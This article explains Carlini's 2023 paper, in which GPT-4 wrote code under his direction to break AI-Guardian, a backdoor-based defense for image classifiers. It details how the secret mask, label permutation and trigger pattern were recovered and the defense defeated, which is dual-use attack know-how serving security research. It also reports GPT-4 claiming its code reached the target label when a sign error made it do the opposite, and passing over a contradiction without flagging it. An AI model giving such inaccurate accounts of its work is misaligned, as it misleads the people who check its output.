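# Carlini's "A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian": GPT-4 as a security research assistant

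## How AI-Guardian was meant to work, and the signs that it would fail

AI-Guardian is a defense meant to keep slightly altered pictures from fooling image classifiers. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) broke it, leaving the defended classifier no more robust than one with no defense. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, designed the attack, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the code. Carlini posted the paper on 20 July 2023, the same year AI-Guardian appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences.

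### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is usually a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A person looking at the altered picture usually doesn't notice the change. The same technique works on inputs other than photographs, and attackers have reason to use it to get malware past a detector or an advertisement past an ad-blocker.

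"Slightly" needs a number, since an attacker who may change a picture without limit can swap it for another. That number is the perturbation budget, written ε. Under the usual definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, an altered input x′ is adversarial if its distance from the original x is at most ε and the classifier gets it wrong. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 0.25 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a quarter of the range. Carlini used this budget against AI-Guardian on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the AI-Guardian paper had considered it too. Real attackers don't obey limits like this, but the 2019 guide defends their use by arguing that a model which fails under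 small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

The standard way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label y′, PGD looks for a solution to this problem:

minimise L(f(x′), y′) over x′, subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here f is the classifier and L is the loss, a number that shrinks as f gets closer to predicting y′. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of L, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the loss. PGD moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value (this is the "projection"), and repeats. An attacker without the weights can run PGD on a similar network and try the result on the real target.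 This is called a transfer attack, and it often works.

### Why most defenses had already failed

Carlini wrote in 2023 that the vast majority of defenses published at top conferences were quickly broken. Citing earlier breaks by himself and others, he added that a break typically took a few hours and required no new technical ideas. According to the 2019 guide, one group of researchers who re-examined the defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference spent five times longer re-implementing them than testing their security.

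Robustness is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy. Researchers can measure accuracy by running the classifier on a few thousand pictures and counting the correct answers. Robustness depends on the worst picture within the budget, which nobody can usually compute exactly, so researchers run attacks and report how often they succeed. A low success rate can mean that the defense is good or that someone set the attack up badly. Carlini and colleagues describe a common cause of misleadingly low rates, called gradient masking. The defense spoils the gradients that PGD relies on, so PGD fails, but an attacker can still find adversarial examples by changing the loss function or searching without gradients.

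They recommend adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against a particular defense after learning how it works. Running existing attacks with default settings provides little evidence of robustness, because other people tuned those attacks against other defenses. Researchers have not fully adopted this advice. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that robustness tests still lack common standards for models, attack implementations and amounts of computation, and warns that a model that looks robust under a weak attack may be easy to fool with a better one.

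Some approaches had held up better, including adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and certified defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee. Both reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. The AI-Guardian paper reported near-total protection with almost no loss of accuracy, which would have been a large advance.

### The design

AI-Guardian borrows a technique from attackers, the backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behavior trained into a network. The network works normally until a particular trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, appears in the input, and then it gives an output that the person who planted the backdoor chose in advance. Zhu, Zhang and Chen found in *AI-Guardian* that when a picture contains both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation, in most cases the trigger determines the output. They therefore proposed that the owner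 of a classifier deliberately plant a backdoor, keep the trigger secret, and stamp it on every incoming picture.

A defense has to work in more than "most cases", so Zhu and colleagues added a training scheme to strengthen the backdoor. The defense must also still give the right label for ordinary pictures with the trigger on them. A common kind of backdoor gives every picture with the trigger the same label, which would destroy the information the owner needs. Zhu and colleagues instead used what they call a bijection backdoor, which maps each true label to a different label, one to one, so that the owner can undo the mapping.

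In the notation that Carlini uses, the construction goes as follows.

1. The owner picks a mask M, with a 1 or a 0 for each pixel, and a pattern Z. Together these define the transformation t(x) = M·x + (1−M)·Z. Where the mask is 1 the picture keeps its own pixel, and where it is 0 the pattern overwrites it.
2. The owner picks a permutation P, a reshuffling of the labels.
3. The owner trains a single network f to do two jobs. On an ordinary picture x with true label y, it should give f(x) = y. On the stamped version, it should give f(t(x)) = P(y).
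4. The owner adds a round of adversarial training, with adversarial examples made against an earlier version of the network.
5. In use, the service returns P⁻¹(f(t(x))): it stamps the picture, runs the network, and reverses the shuffle.

The base model f, on its own, labels a clean image of a handwritten 7 as 7. The defended model stamps the image first. If P sends 7 to 2, the network has learned to output 2 for stamped 7s, and P⁻¹ turns that 2 back into a 7, which is the only label the user sees.

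Now an attacker runs PGD on f, altering the 7 until f labels it 1. When the attacker submits this picture to the defended model, the defense stamps the trigger on top of it. If the trigger overrides the perturbation, as Zhu and colleagues intended, the network still outputs 2 and the user still sees 7. Even if the perturbation overrides the trigger and the network outputs 1, P⁻¹ converts that into a 4. The user then sees a wrong answer, but an attacker who doesn't know the permutation can't choose which one.

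Zhu and colleagues reported that AI-Guardian cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, while accuracy on clean data fell by 0.9% and prediction took 0.36% longer. They also extended it to language and speech recognition. They acknowledged that the owner must keep the trigger secure and that the method has no theoretical guarantee. Defenses of this kind normally lack one, but without it, the case for AI-Guardian depends entirely on how good the attacks in the evaluation were.

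### What the attacker is allowed to know

A threat model sets out what the attacker can see and do. In Carlini's description of AI-Guardian's threat model, the attacker has full access to the base model f, including its gradients. The attacker does not know the mask, the pattern or the permutation, but can send images to the defended model and see its outputs.

How much an attacker can learn depends on what each query returns. Carlini gives the attacker the logits, so each query on MNIST returns ten numbers. A service that returned only the winning label would reveal much less, because a small change in the input can shift all ten scores without changing the label. Zhu and colleagues don't specify what a query returns in the poster summarising their defense, so the claim that the attacker gets logits rests on Carlini's account. He says that he worked under the original paper's threat model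 and that AI-Guardian's authors acknowledged that his attack fools their defense.

The owner publishes f and hides t so that people can use the base model freely, without protection, while the protected version runs on the owner's server. Zhu and colleagues argued that the trigger is safe there because an attacker would have to hack the server to get it. This argument is weak because the base model and the defended model are the same network. The owner trained f to shuffle its labels when the trigger is present, so the attacker's copy of the weights already contains traces of the secrets. The attacker can also run any picture through both versions and compare the scores.

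### The warning signs

Carlini lists where AI-Guardian's evaluation departs from the checklist in the 2019 guide. The guide warns against applying the checklist mechanically, because some of the strongest defenses known at the time failed some items and a useless defense could pass them all. But a few of AI-Guardian's departures are clear errors, because the reported numbers could not be right.

In the clearest case, the AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks with a perturbation budget of 2.0 succeeded less than 30% of the time. Carlini calls this "completely impossible". Pixels run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1.0 is already enough to turn any picture into any other. An attacker who wants the label 3 can replace the whole image with an ordinary picture of a 3, which the defended model is supposed to label correctly. This attack needs no gradients and no knowledge of the secrets, and it should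 work nearly every time. If PGD does worse, then something is wrong with how the evaluators ran it, and its low success rates at small budgets are not evidence of robustness either.

A similar problem affects the test in which the attacker may replace the central 90% of the image. The reported attack success rate stayed below 15%. Carlini considers this mathematically possible but exceptionally unlikely, because the classifier would have to have learned to ignore nearly everything in the picture. This would be even stranger on MNIST, where the digits sit in the middle of the frame and the outer tenth is blank background.

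Another warning sign was that attack success sometimes fell as the budget grew. On MNIST, AutoPGD (a version of PGD that sets its own step size) succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 and less than 10% of the time at 1.0. Every plot in the relevant figure had several such drops. A competent attack can't get worse as the budget grows, because any altered picture allowed at 0.75 is also allowed at 1.0, so the attack could at least reuse its old solutions. *SDM* (2026) shows the normal pattern on a different dataset of small color photographs, against a classifier with a baseline defense. AutoPGD's success there climbs at every step, from about 60% at the smallest budget to over 99% at the largest, which is still less than a tenth of the pixel range. Success rates are hard to compare across datasets, but the curve should rise on any of them. The 2019 guide also recommends extending the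 curve until attacks reach 100%, to check that they work at all, but AI-Guardian's curves never reached that level.

These problems discredit the evaluation but don't show that the defense itself is weak. The reasons to expect weakness come from how AI-Guardian handles its secrets.

Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how a system works and lacks only a key. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense against adversarial examples may also have a key, provided the owner can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's output. An attacker who knows what the output would be without the vector can subtract that from the observed output to recover the vector. AI-Guardian is close to this example, because its mask, pattern and permutation are fixed and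 the attacker has the base model to compare against. They are also not easy to replace, because the owner trained f around one trigger and would have to train it again for a new one.

Because so much depended on the secret, Carlini was surprised that the AI-Guardian paper neither tried to extract it through queries nor argued that doing so would be hard. Zhu and colleagues did try existing trigger-recovery tools, including Neural Cleanse and TABOR, and reported that none could recover their trigger. This is some evidence that the secret is hard to extract, but the 2019 guide discounts evidence of this kind. The tools were designed to find backdoors that an adversary had planted in someone else's model, not for an attacker who can query a defended model and its undefended counterpart side by side.

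The AI-Guardian paper also never defined the set of possible keys. It suggested that users "try different patterns". In cryptography, the number of possible keys determines how hard guessing is, but the paper gives no such number. The checklist also calls for attacking a defense across its randomness. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger could sample many possible triggers and look for one perturbation that works against most of them. The AI-Guardian evaluation did not include this attack, and an outsider could not run it faithfully without knowing the set of triggers to sample from.

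Carlini chose AI-Guardian from the hundreds of defenses published every year because a top security conference had accepted it and because it was, in his words, "obviously insecure". He expected the break to succeed before GPT-4 wrote any code. AI-Guardian is therefore a fair test of whether the model could implement an expert's attack, but a poor test of whether it could find a weakness that experts had missed.

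## How the attack recovered the secrets, and what it measured

Carlini extracted AI-Guardian's mask, then its permutation, then its secret pattern, and then ran ordinary PGD on a private copy of the defended model. The extraction takes 785 queries for 28×28 MNIST digits. After that, the attacker can build any number of adversarial examples without querying the defended model again.

### The mask

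Changing a pixel that the trigger overwrites can't affect the output, because the network receives the same input either way. So the attacker changes one pixel at a time and checks whether the logits change.

Take a made-up 3×3 picture, with its pixels numbered 1 to 9 row by row from the top left. The trigger covers pixels 6, 8 and 9:

```
M =  1 1 1       Z =  . . .
     1 1 0            . . 1
     1 0 0            . 0 1
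```

The attacker first submits an all-black picture, nine zeros. The defense stamps it, so the network receives 0 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 0 1 and returns, say, the logits (2.1, −0.3, 0.8). Next the attacker submits a black picture with pixel 1 turned white. The mask lets that pixel through, so the network receives 1 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 0 1, and the logits change to about (1.9, −0.1, 0.8). When the attacker turns pixel 6 white instead, the pattern overwrites it, so the network receives the same input as for the black picture and returns exactly the same logits. Pixels 8 and 9 give the same result. After ten queries, one for the black picture and one for each pixel, the attacker knows the whole mask.

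A picture W pixels wide and H pixels high takes WH + 1 queries, which is where the 785 comes from. A 224×224 photograph would take 50,177. The method could fail if turning a surviving pixel from black to white changed none of the network's scores. That doesn't seem to happen in practice. Carlini trained 100 models, each with a different random mask, and recovered every mask perfectly.

### The permutation

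If P maps 7 to 2, the owner has trained f so that at least one small change, the trigger, makes it label almost any 7 as a 2. The owner did not train f to change 7 to 5 in this way. An attacker with the weights of f can therefore look for label changes that are unusually easy to cause.

Carlini does this for every pair of a source label and a target label, using PGD to search for a single perturbation that pushes many pictures of the source label towards the target (a "universal" adversarial perturbation). PGD runs for only ten steps. With more steps it might find working perturbations for pairs unrelated to the permutation, but in ten it succeeds only where the change is easy. The loss remaining after the last step measures how difficult the change is.

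Here is what the result might look like for a classifier with four labels. The numbers are invented, and lower means easier.

| Source label | Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 2.9 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | – | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | – | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.2 | – |

Taking the lowest number in each row gives 0→2, 1→0, 2→3 and 3→1, which is the permutation. This rule could assign the same target to two rows. A matching algorithm would prevent that by finding the best one-to-one assignment over the whole table, but Carlini found that he didn't need one. He trained 100 models with different random permutations and recovered every permutation perfectly.

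The table omits the diagonal because turning a 3 into a 3 requires no change. If a random permutation leaves a label in place, no other target in that label's row should stand out. The paper's description of the rule doesn't cover this case, though the reported results imply that the code handled it somehow.

This stage sends no queries to the defended model at all. The secret permutation leaks entirely from the weights that the owner published.

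### The pattern

Recovering a trigger from a backdoored network is generally hard, and Zhu and colleagues relied on that in AI-Guardian. They reported that model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct hidden data from a trained network, could not recover their trigger. Carlini's problem was easier because he could compare the network with and without the trigger, and he already knew where the trigger sat and how it shuffled the labels.

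All that is left is to find the pixel values. The attacker guesses a pattern Z′, simulates the defense with it, and adjusts the guess until the simulation gives the same outputs as the real service:

minimise over Z′ the average over x of ‖ P⁻¹[f(t(x))] − P⁻¹[f(M·x + (1−M)·Z′)] ‖

The first term is the list of logits that the defended model returned for picture x. The attacker records it once and treats it as a constant. The attacker computes the second term with their own copy of f, so they can take its gradient with respect to Z′ and improve the guess by gradient descent. The permutation has to come first because the two lists of logits would otherwise be in different orders.

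An MNIST pattern has at most 784 unknown pixel values, and each query returns ten numbers. Carlini therefore puts the number of queries needed at 78 (strictly 78.4), the point at which the attacker has about as many equations as unknowns. This is a rule of thumb, since the equations aren't linear, but fewer queries would probably be enough because the pattern matters only where the mask is 0. The first test trigger in the paper's transcript covers a 2×2 block in each corner, so it has only 16 pixels, and two queries already return 20 numbers.

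The attacker doesn't have to make these queries. The fit works with any pictures for which the attacker has the defended model's logits, and recovering the mask has already produced 785 sets of logits. Some are duplicates, because changing a pixel that the trigger overwrites gives the same logits as the black picture, but a small trigger still leaves hundreds of distinct sets. An earlier version of this stage, which used no gradients, needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

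Carlini tested the pattern recovery on another 100 models with random patterns and reports an exact match every time, "rounded to the nearest integer". He doesn't say what scale the pixel values use. If they run from 0 to 255, the recovered patterns match the originals to the exact gray level. If they run from 0 to 1, rounding only separates black from white, so the claim is much weaker. The success of the full attack suggests that the recovered patterns were at least close enough to use.

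### The full attack

With all three secrets, the attacker can run an exact copy of the defended model. The copy has ordinary gradients, so PGD works on it as it would on any undefended classifier. Suppose the attacker wants the user to see a 1, and P maps 1 to 6. The attacker then uses PGD to find a perturbation that makes the network output 6 on the stamped picture. The pixels under the trigger have zero gradient, so PGD changes only the other pixels. The trigger no longer has the advantage that AI-Guardian's design relied on, because PGD optimises the perturbation with the trigger already in place.

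Carlini first ran the complete attack on 100 models that he had trained with random secrets. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, the targeted attack success rate was above 90% on every model, and accuracy fell to 0%. These models may have been easier targets than the real defense, because the training code at the start of the transcript omits AI-Guardian's adversarial training step.

The test on AI-Guardian's own released models is therefore more important. The attack reached a 92% targeted success rate at the same budget, compared with the 3.2% average that AI-Guardian claimed, and again reduced accuracy to 0%. If the recovered secrets were exact, secrecy had little to do with the remaining 8%, which were images that PGD didn't get classified as the chosen label within the budget.

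Carlini reports no figures for other kinds of data. He attacked one of the settings where AI-Guardian claimed robustness and argued that breaking one claim is enough to show the scheme is insecure. That argument is fair for a security claim, but it leaves the language and speech versions untested. For images, none of the attack's three stages is specific to digits. More labels would mean more pairs to try when recovering the permutation (9,900 for a hundred labels, compared with 90 for ten), but the attacker does all of that work on their own computer.

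### Was it 0% or 8%?

The paper's introduction says that the attacks reduce AI-Guardian's robustness "from a claimed 98% to just 8%", but the results section says that accuracy fell to 0%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The 8% is most likely what remains after subtracting the 92% targeted success rate from 100%. This is an inference, but it would make both numbers correct. Out of 100 altered pictures, 92 receive the wrong label that the attacker chose, and the other 8 receive some other wrong label. Counting failed targeted attacks as robustness gives 8%. Robust accuracy in the usual sense, the share of pictures still labeled correctly under attack, is 0%.

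On this reading, the introduction understates the break. A self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign is still unsafe even if the attacker wanted it to see a speed limit sign. Carlini doesn't explain the "claimed 98%" either. Zhu and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 3.2%, which would leave 96.8%, so the 98% may come from a single dataset or attack.

### The reply from AI-Guardian's authors

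AI-Guardian's three authors accepted that the attack broke their defense. They had released their source code and discussed the defense with Carlini, and they commented on early drafts of his paper. In comments reported in the press, however, one of them, Shengzhi Zhang, said that the attack needs the classifier's confidence scores, which a deployed system may not reveal, and that a newer prototype of the defense resists it.

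The first of these is correct about the attack as published. Confidence scores are logits rescaled to be positive and add up to 1. They work nearly as well as logits for this attack, because taking their logarithms recovers the logits up to a shared constant. If the service returned only the predicted label, the mask recovery would fail because almost every pixel would look as if the trigger covered it. The pattern recovery would also fail, because it compares scores.

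The permutation recovery would still work, at least as the paper describes it, because it never queries the defended model. However, the code in the transcript searches for perturbations only in the pixels under the trigger, so it takes the recovered mask as an input. The paper describes a search without that restriction but doesn't report testing it separately.

An attacker who sees only labels could probably still recover the mask, though Carlini didn't test this. The attacker could blend a picture that the service labels 7 with one that it labels 2, and keep halving the interval to find the mix where the label switches. Twenty queries would locate the switch to about one part in a million. The two labels are almost tied there, so making any pixel that reaches the network either slightly brighter or slightly darker should switch the label. The attacker would try both changes on each pixel.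 If neither switches the label, the pixel is under the trigger. For MNIST this would take about 1,600 queries, roughly double the number in the original attack. It would be less reliable than comparing logits, because a pixel with very little influence might not break the tie, and a service that accepts only 256 gray levels would keep the attacker from getting as close to the tie.

The same trick would help recover the pattern. Each near-tie the attacker finds gives one equation, which sets the scores of two known labels equal on the stamped picture. A 16-pixel trigger would need at least 16 of these, or about 320 queries, and a trigger covering most of the picture would need many thousands. Withholding the scores would therefore make the attack slower and more awkward, but it probably wouldn't keep the secrets safe for long.

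The appendix also gives some direct evidence against the first qualification. Carlini mentions there that he developed an attack that makes no queries, so hiding the scores can't stop it. He says it "worked well, but not as well as the query attack", and he left it out of the main paper for clarity. He gives no success rate, so it's hard to know how strong this evidence is.

One request in the transcript is probably for this attack, judging by its place in the sequence. Carlini asked for a version of PGD that runs on the base model and puts random noise into the two-pixel border of the picture at every step. An adversarial example that works whatever the border contains has a good chance of still working after a trigger is stamped over it. This version relies on the trigger being at the edge of the picture, so a trigger placed elsewhere might defeat it.

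Zhang's second qualification is harder to check. A Boston University faculty profile, *Shengzhi Zhang*, lists a successor by the same three authors, *AI-Shielder*, published in 2025 in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*. It may be the prototype Zhang had in mind. Its subtitle, "Exploiting Backdoors to Defend against Adversarial Attacks", shows that it keeps the basic idea. No attack on it seems to have appeared, but that is weak evidence of security. So is publication in a good journal, since AI-Guardian passed review at a top conference. An obvious test would be to run the permutation recovery on AI-Shielder. If the owner still publishes a network trained to shuffle its labels when the trigger is present, a more complicated trigger or a server that returns less information would not by itself prevent an attacker from recovering the shuffle from the weights.

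## What GPT-4 did, what Carlini did, and the limits he reported

Carlini included his conversation with GPT-4 as an appendix. It is dated 7 June 2023, six weeks before he posted the paper, and runs from a first description of AI-Guardian to the final attack. He sent about 25 messages, and GPT-4 answered each one with code and a short explanation. In about ten of his messages, he reported or corrected a fault in GPT-4's code.

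Carlini says the transcript is complete. Three times he rewrote a message because the first version was so vague that GPT-4's answer was useless, but he never went back several turns to erase a failed attempt. He kept the false starts because prompting a model for an attack is much easier once you know which attack works, and in real research you don't know that at the start.

### From a description to a working attack

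Carlini didn't have the AI-Guardian code when he began, so he described the defense in five numbered steps and asked GPT-4 to build it. GPT-4 returned a small network with functions to train and test it. He then asked for PGD and a function to measure how often PGD succeeded.

Next, to recover the mask, Carlini described the method of changing one pixel at a time, and GPT-4's code worked on the first try. He then tried to save queries by testing whole blocks of pixels and splitting a block into quarters whenever the output changed. GPT-4 wrote this too, but it doesn't help much, because a block can be skipped only if the trigger covers all of it. Every pixel outside the trigger still needs its own test, on top of the tests for the blocks around it. When the trigger is four tiny corners, this takes more queries than going pixel by pixel. Another of his ideas, comparing the base model's output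 with the defended model's, also failed, and the published attack tests pixels one at a time.

Carlini then tried to recover the pattern. He had GPT-4 try all 256 gray levels at each pixel and keep the one that brought the base and defended outputs closest together. He also tried nudging the pictures in random directions. Neither approach could work, because he hadn't yet realised that he needed the permutation first. He eventually wrote, "Let's take a step back and first recover the permutation." He told GPT-4 to take 128 training pictures with the same label and use gradient descent to find a pattern that changed how the base model labeled them. After a few corrections, GPT-4 produced a function that tried every pair of labels and kept the easiest target for each source.

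According to Carlini's summary, the next step was the first version of the pattern recovery, which needed many queries. He doesn't ask for it anywhere in the transcript, so he probably reran one of the earlier functions with the labels put back in order.

One of the more impressive exchanges began when Carlini asked for noise in the picture's border, probably for the zero-query attack. GPT-4 first added the noise to the adversarial example itself, where it accumulated. Carlini replied that he wanted examples "robust to noise in an EoT style". EoT, or expectation over transformation, is a standard technique for making adversarial examples that work on average across many random changes. GPT-4 expanded the abbreviation and wrote a correct version, which adds fresh noise to a temporary copy, computes the gradient from that copy, and then discards it.

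By now AI-Guardian's developers had sent Carlini their code. It used TensorFlow, a machine learning library he dislikes, and his attacks used PyTorch, another such library, so he asked GPT-4 to convert the weights to PyTorch. The two libraries store the dimensions of a layer's weights in different orders, and GPT-4 got the order wrong. Carlini pasted in the error message, but the next version was wrong too. He then told GPT-4 to handle the two types of layer separately, which fixed the ordering, and he fixed one more shape error himself. He calls these mistakes "human-like" and says he has made them hundreds of times.

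Carlini's last request was for the efficient pattern recovery, and he specified the inputs, the loss and the use of gradient descent. GPT-4's first version applied the permutation to the image's color channels, so he reminded it that the permutation is over the output labels. He also told it to keep pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, an assumption in the TensorFlow code that he admitted he hadn't mentioned.

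Carlini supplied every attack idea in the transcript, and he blames himself, not GPT-4, for the ones that failed. He thanks Florian Tramèr, another researcher, for pointing him to AI-Guardian, so the choice of target also came from a person. GPT-4 turned Carlini's descriptions into code and filled in details he left open, such as layer sizes and optimisers.

### Errors in the printed code

Carlini caught GPT-4's most basic mistake early. Its version of PGD raised the loss for the attacker's chosen label instead of lowering it, which pushed each image away from that label. He told GPT-4 the sign was wrong and fixed it in his own copy of the code. He also caught a mistake in the block-by-block mask search, where GPT-4 tried to fit a full 28×28 array into one quarter of the image.

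The sign error came back in the permutation recovery. At first, Carlini wanted a pattern that made the model as wrong as possible about the original label, so GPT-4 correctly put a minus sign in front of the loss. He then asked it to make the model output a chosen target label instead. GPT-4 swapped in the new label but kept the minus sign:

```
loss = -criterion(preds, target_label_tensor)
```

Here `criterion` is large when the model is far from predicting the target. The optimiser minimises `loss`, so the minus sign makes it drive the model away from the target. Under the code, GPT-4 nevertheless wrote that the output becomes the target label. Carlini answered "Very good" and moved on. A search built on this function would favor the targets that are easiest to avoid, so it could hardly have recovered 100 permutations out of 100. Carlini must have fixed the sign at some point, but he doesn't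 mention it.

Another error that the paper does not mention is harmless. Carlini asked for a checkerboard as the secret pattern, but GPT-4 made each pixel black or white at random and described the resulting noise in a comment as a checkerboard. This does not matter because the attack has to work on any pattern, and Carlini later tested it on random ones.

The printed code has several other faults that he doesn't comment on:

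| Part of the code | What the printed version does |
| --- | --- |
| Training and testing the defense | Training compares the defended output with the shuffled label, but testing compares it with the true label |
| Measuring PGD's success | It subtracts the share of pictures that got the chosen label from 1, so a perfect attack scores 0% |
| Repeated rounds of pattern recovery | No round uses the previous round's guess, so each one gives the same answer |
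| Attack using the recovered secrets | PGD receives only the predicted label, which has no gradient |
| Final pattern recovery | It fits a separate pattern to each picture |

The scoring fault would have hidden the sign error in PGD. An attack that pushed images away from the chosen label would almost never have produced that label, so the function would have returned a success rate near 100%. Someone who trusted that number would have kept using a broken attack.

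The last fault affects the main result. If each picture has its own pattern, its ten logits have to determine at least 16 unknown pixels, even with the small corner trigger. Ten logits are too few for the exact recovery Carlini reports. GPT-4's last printed version still has this fault, so he must have changed it afterwards.

### How much of the code did GPT-4 write?

Carlini writes in the abstract, "We write none of the code to attack this model." Later in the paper, he says he fixed simple bugs by hand when that was faster than asking GPT-4 to. In the transcript, he mentions edits to "my copy", including changes to make the code run on a graphics processor.

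These statements are consistent if "write" means composing a function from scratch. Fixing the faults above takes little new code. Removing a minus sign fixes the permutation recovery, and a small change to one line would make all the pictures share a pattern. But the attack wouldn't have worked without these edits, so it's more accurate to say that GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the code and Carlini debugged it. The appendix doesn't include his edited copy, so readers can't count the lines he changed.

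Carlini was more precise about the paper's prose, which he color-coded. His own text is black, his prompts are red, and text that GPT-4 mostly wrote is dark blue. He checked the blue passages for accuracy and edited them lightly. If he had to rewrite a passage, he made it black, so some of the black text may have started as a GPT-4 draft. He asked GPT-4 for help with the simpler parts, which he would normally give to a junior author. His prompts are detailed, and the one for the background section lists the points to cover, the papers to cite and often the number of sentences.

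GPT-4 may have corrected an error in one of these prompts. In his notes on the permutation attack, Carlini mistakenly swapped P and P⁻¹. The published paragraph uses them correctly, but Carlini edited the text, so it isn't clear whether he or GPT-4 fixed the mistake.

### Carlini's own assessment

Carlini has "no doubt" that he could have written the attack faster himself, but says that GPT-4 sometimes turned ambiguous instructions into code faster than he could have. Both can be true because GPT-4 answered each prompt in less than a minute, but Carlini had to write the prompts, find the mistakes and explain them.

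Carlini lists several strengths. GPT-4 needed no introduction to the common attacks, while a new human collaborator has to be told what to read and needs time to understand it. It was always available, didn't get tired or distracted, and was good at code that is "easy-but-annoying to write". Carlini says that it almost never made mistakes in routine code such as training loops, and that all its errors were in the complicated algorithmic parts. This seems generous, since the printed training function has a label error, and converting weights between two libraries, which took GPT-4 three tries, is fairly routine work.

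The limits he reports match the transcript better. One is that the operator needs expertise. Carlini saw that the PGD code was wrong and knew what to change, and he had to work out for himself that the permutation came before the pattern.

He also says that GPT-4 didn't ask for help or say when it was confused, and that if an instruction was unclear, it wrote code that did something else. In one example from the transcript, Carlini defined the mask as 0 wherever the trigger overwrites a pixel, but mistakenly told GPT-4 to mark those pixels 1 when he asked for code to extract the mask. GPT-4 did so and explained why 1 was correct, without pointing out the contradiction. In his next request, which was for the pattern, Carlini went back to 0. Run together as printed, the two functions would have searched for the pattern in the pixels that the trigger leaves unchanged.

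GPT-4 occasionally gave unprompted warnings. When it converted the zero-query attack to a targeted one, it wrote that the success measure might need adjusting, but it left the measure unchanged.

Carlini also complained that he had to correct the same types of error repeatedly, whereas a person usually learns from being told once. The sign error is a good example, although he doesn't cite it. GPT-4's knowledge was also fixed, so a recent paper it hadn't seen in training would stay unfamiliar.

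The most important limit for research is that GPT-4, in Carlini's view, knew only common patterns. He found it hard to convey ideas to it that the literature rarely discusses, whereas people can generalise well from a single paper. "Fortunately breaking this paper did not require new ideas," he writes. He could describe every stage of the attack in terms of familiar tools such as gradient descent and universal perturbations.

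Carlini sums up GPT-4 as less like a human coauthor and more like a calculator with common algorithms built in. Like a calculator, it is fast and will carry out instructions that make no sense. But it is less reliable. A mathematician can normally trust a calculator's arithmetic, while Carlini had to check GPT-4's code, which he could do because he already knew how to write it.

He also compares GPT-4 with four undergraduates he had supervised on an earlier paper. They had no experience with adversarial attacks, and he advised them without writing any of the experiment code. He calls this a comparison of "n=1" anecdotes and hopes that other researchers will share theirs.

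The students had a harder job than GPT-4, which had one defense to break and an expert telling it how. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked four defenses that try to detect altered pictures. An attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and progress against one often undoes progress against the other. Their new version of PGD works on one at a time and removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other. It reduced accuracy to 0% on all four defenses, and the detectors did worse than random guessing. Because the tasks were so different, the comparison can show how supervising a model differs from supervising students, but not which of them is the better researcher.

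### Limits of a single case

Carlini didn't time the work or rewrite the attack without GPT-4. A second attempt wouldn't have been a fair comparison anyway, because he would already have known which ideas worked. The usual solution is to randomly assign many tasks to be done with or without AI. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the AI tools of early 2025 (quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*).

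METR (2026) reports a 20% slowdown when developers used AI. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. Untimed impressions can therefore be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Unlike those developers, Carlini thought the AI he used, GPT-4, slowed him down, but he doesn't estimate how much time he lost.

The case also can't show whether GPT-4 would help someone with less experience. A tool that lets novices break defenses is more worrying than one that saves experts coding time. The transcript gives some reason to doubt that a novice could have broken AI-Guardian with GPT-4 in 2023, because they would have needed to come up with the attack, order its stages correctly, and notice errors like the minus sign. But nobody tried, and a novice might have prompted GPT-4 differently, for example by asking it for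 attack ideas, which Carlini never did.

Because Carlini chose an obviously insecure target, the transcript gives little evidence of how GPT-4 would have performed against a stronger defense, where even an expert doesn't know which attack to ask for.

Carlini's view of these tools has since changed. In *How I Use "AI"* (Carlini, 2024), he estimates that language models have made him at least 50% more productive at programming on an average project, though they still couldn't do the interesting parts. This estimate is also an impression rather than a timed measurement. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), he calls the claim that language models can't generalise from a small amount of data "already partly wrong", citing OpenAI's newer o3 model, which solved abstract puzzles from fewer than four examples each.

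A controlled comparison has also become harder to run. METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 but considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

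## How the paper has been cited, and what later tests found

Carlini's paper reported that AI-Guardian doesn't work and that GPT-4 could write the code that proves it. Later authors have cited the paper for one result or the other, but rarely for both.

### Two ways of citing the paper

The clearest citation for GPT-4's role came within weeks, in the August 2023 survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*. A short passage headed "LLMs as adversarial assistants" accurately describes GPT-4 as a digital research assistant that generated code on Carlini's instructions. The passage is in a background section on adversarial examples, before the chapter on threats such as fraud and malware, so even this survey doesn't treat the paper as a case of criminal misuse.

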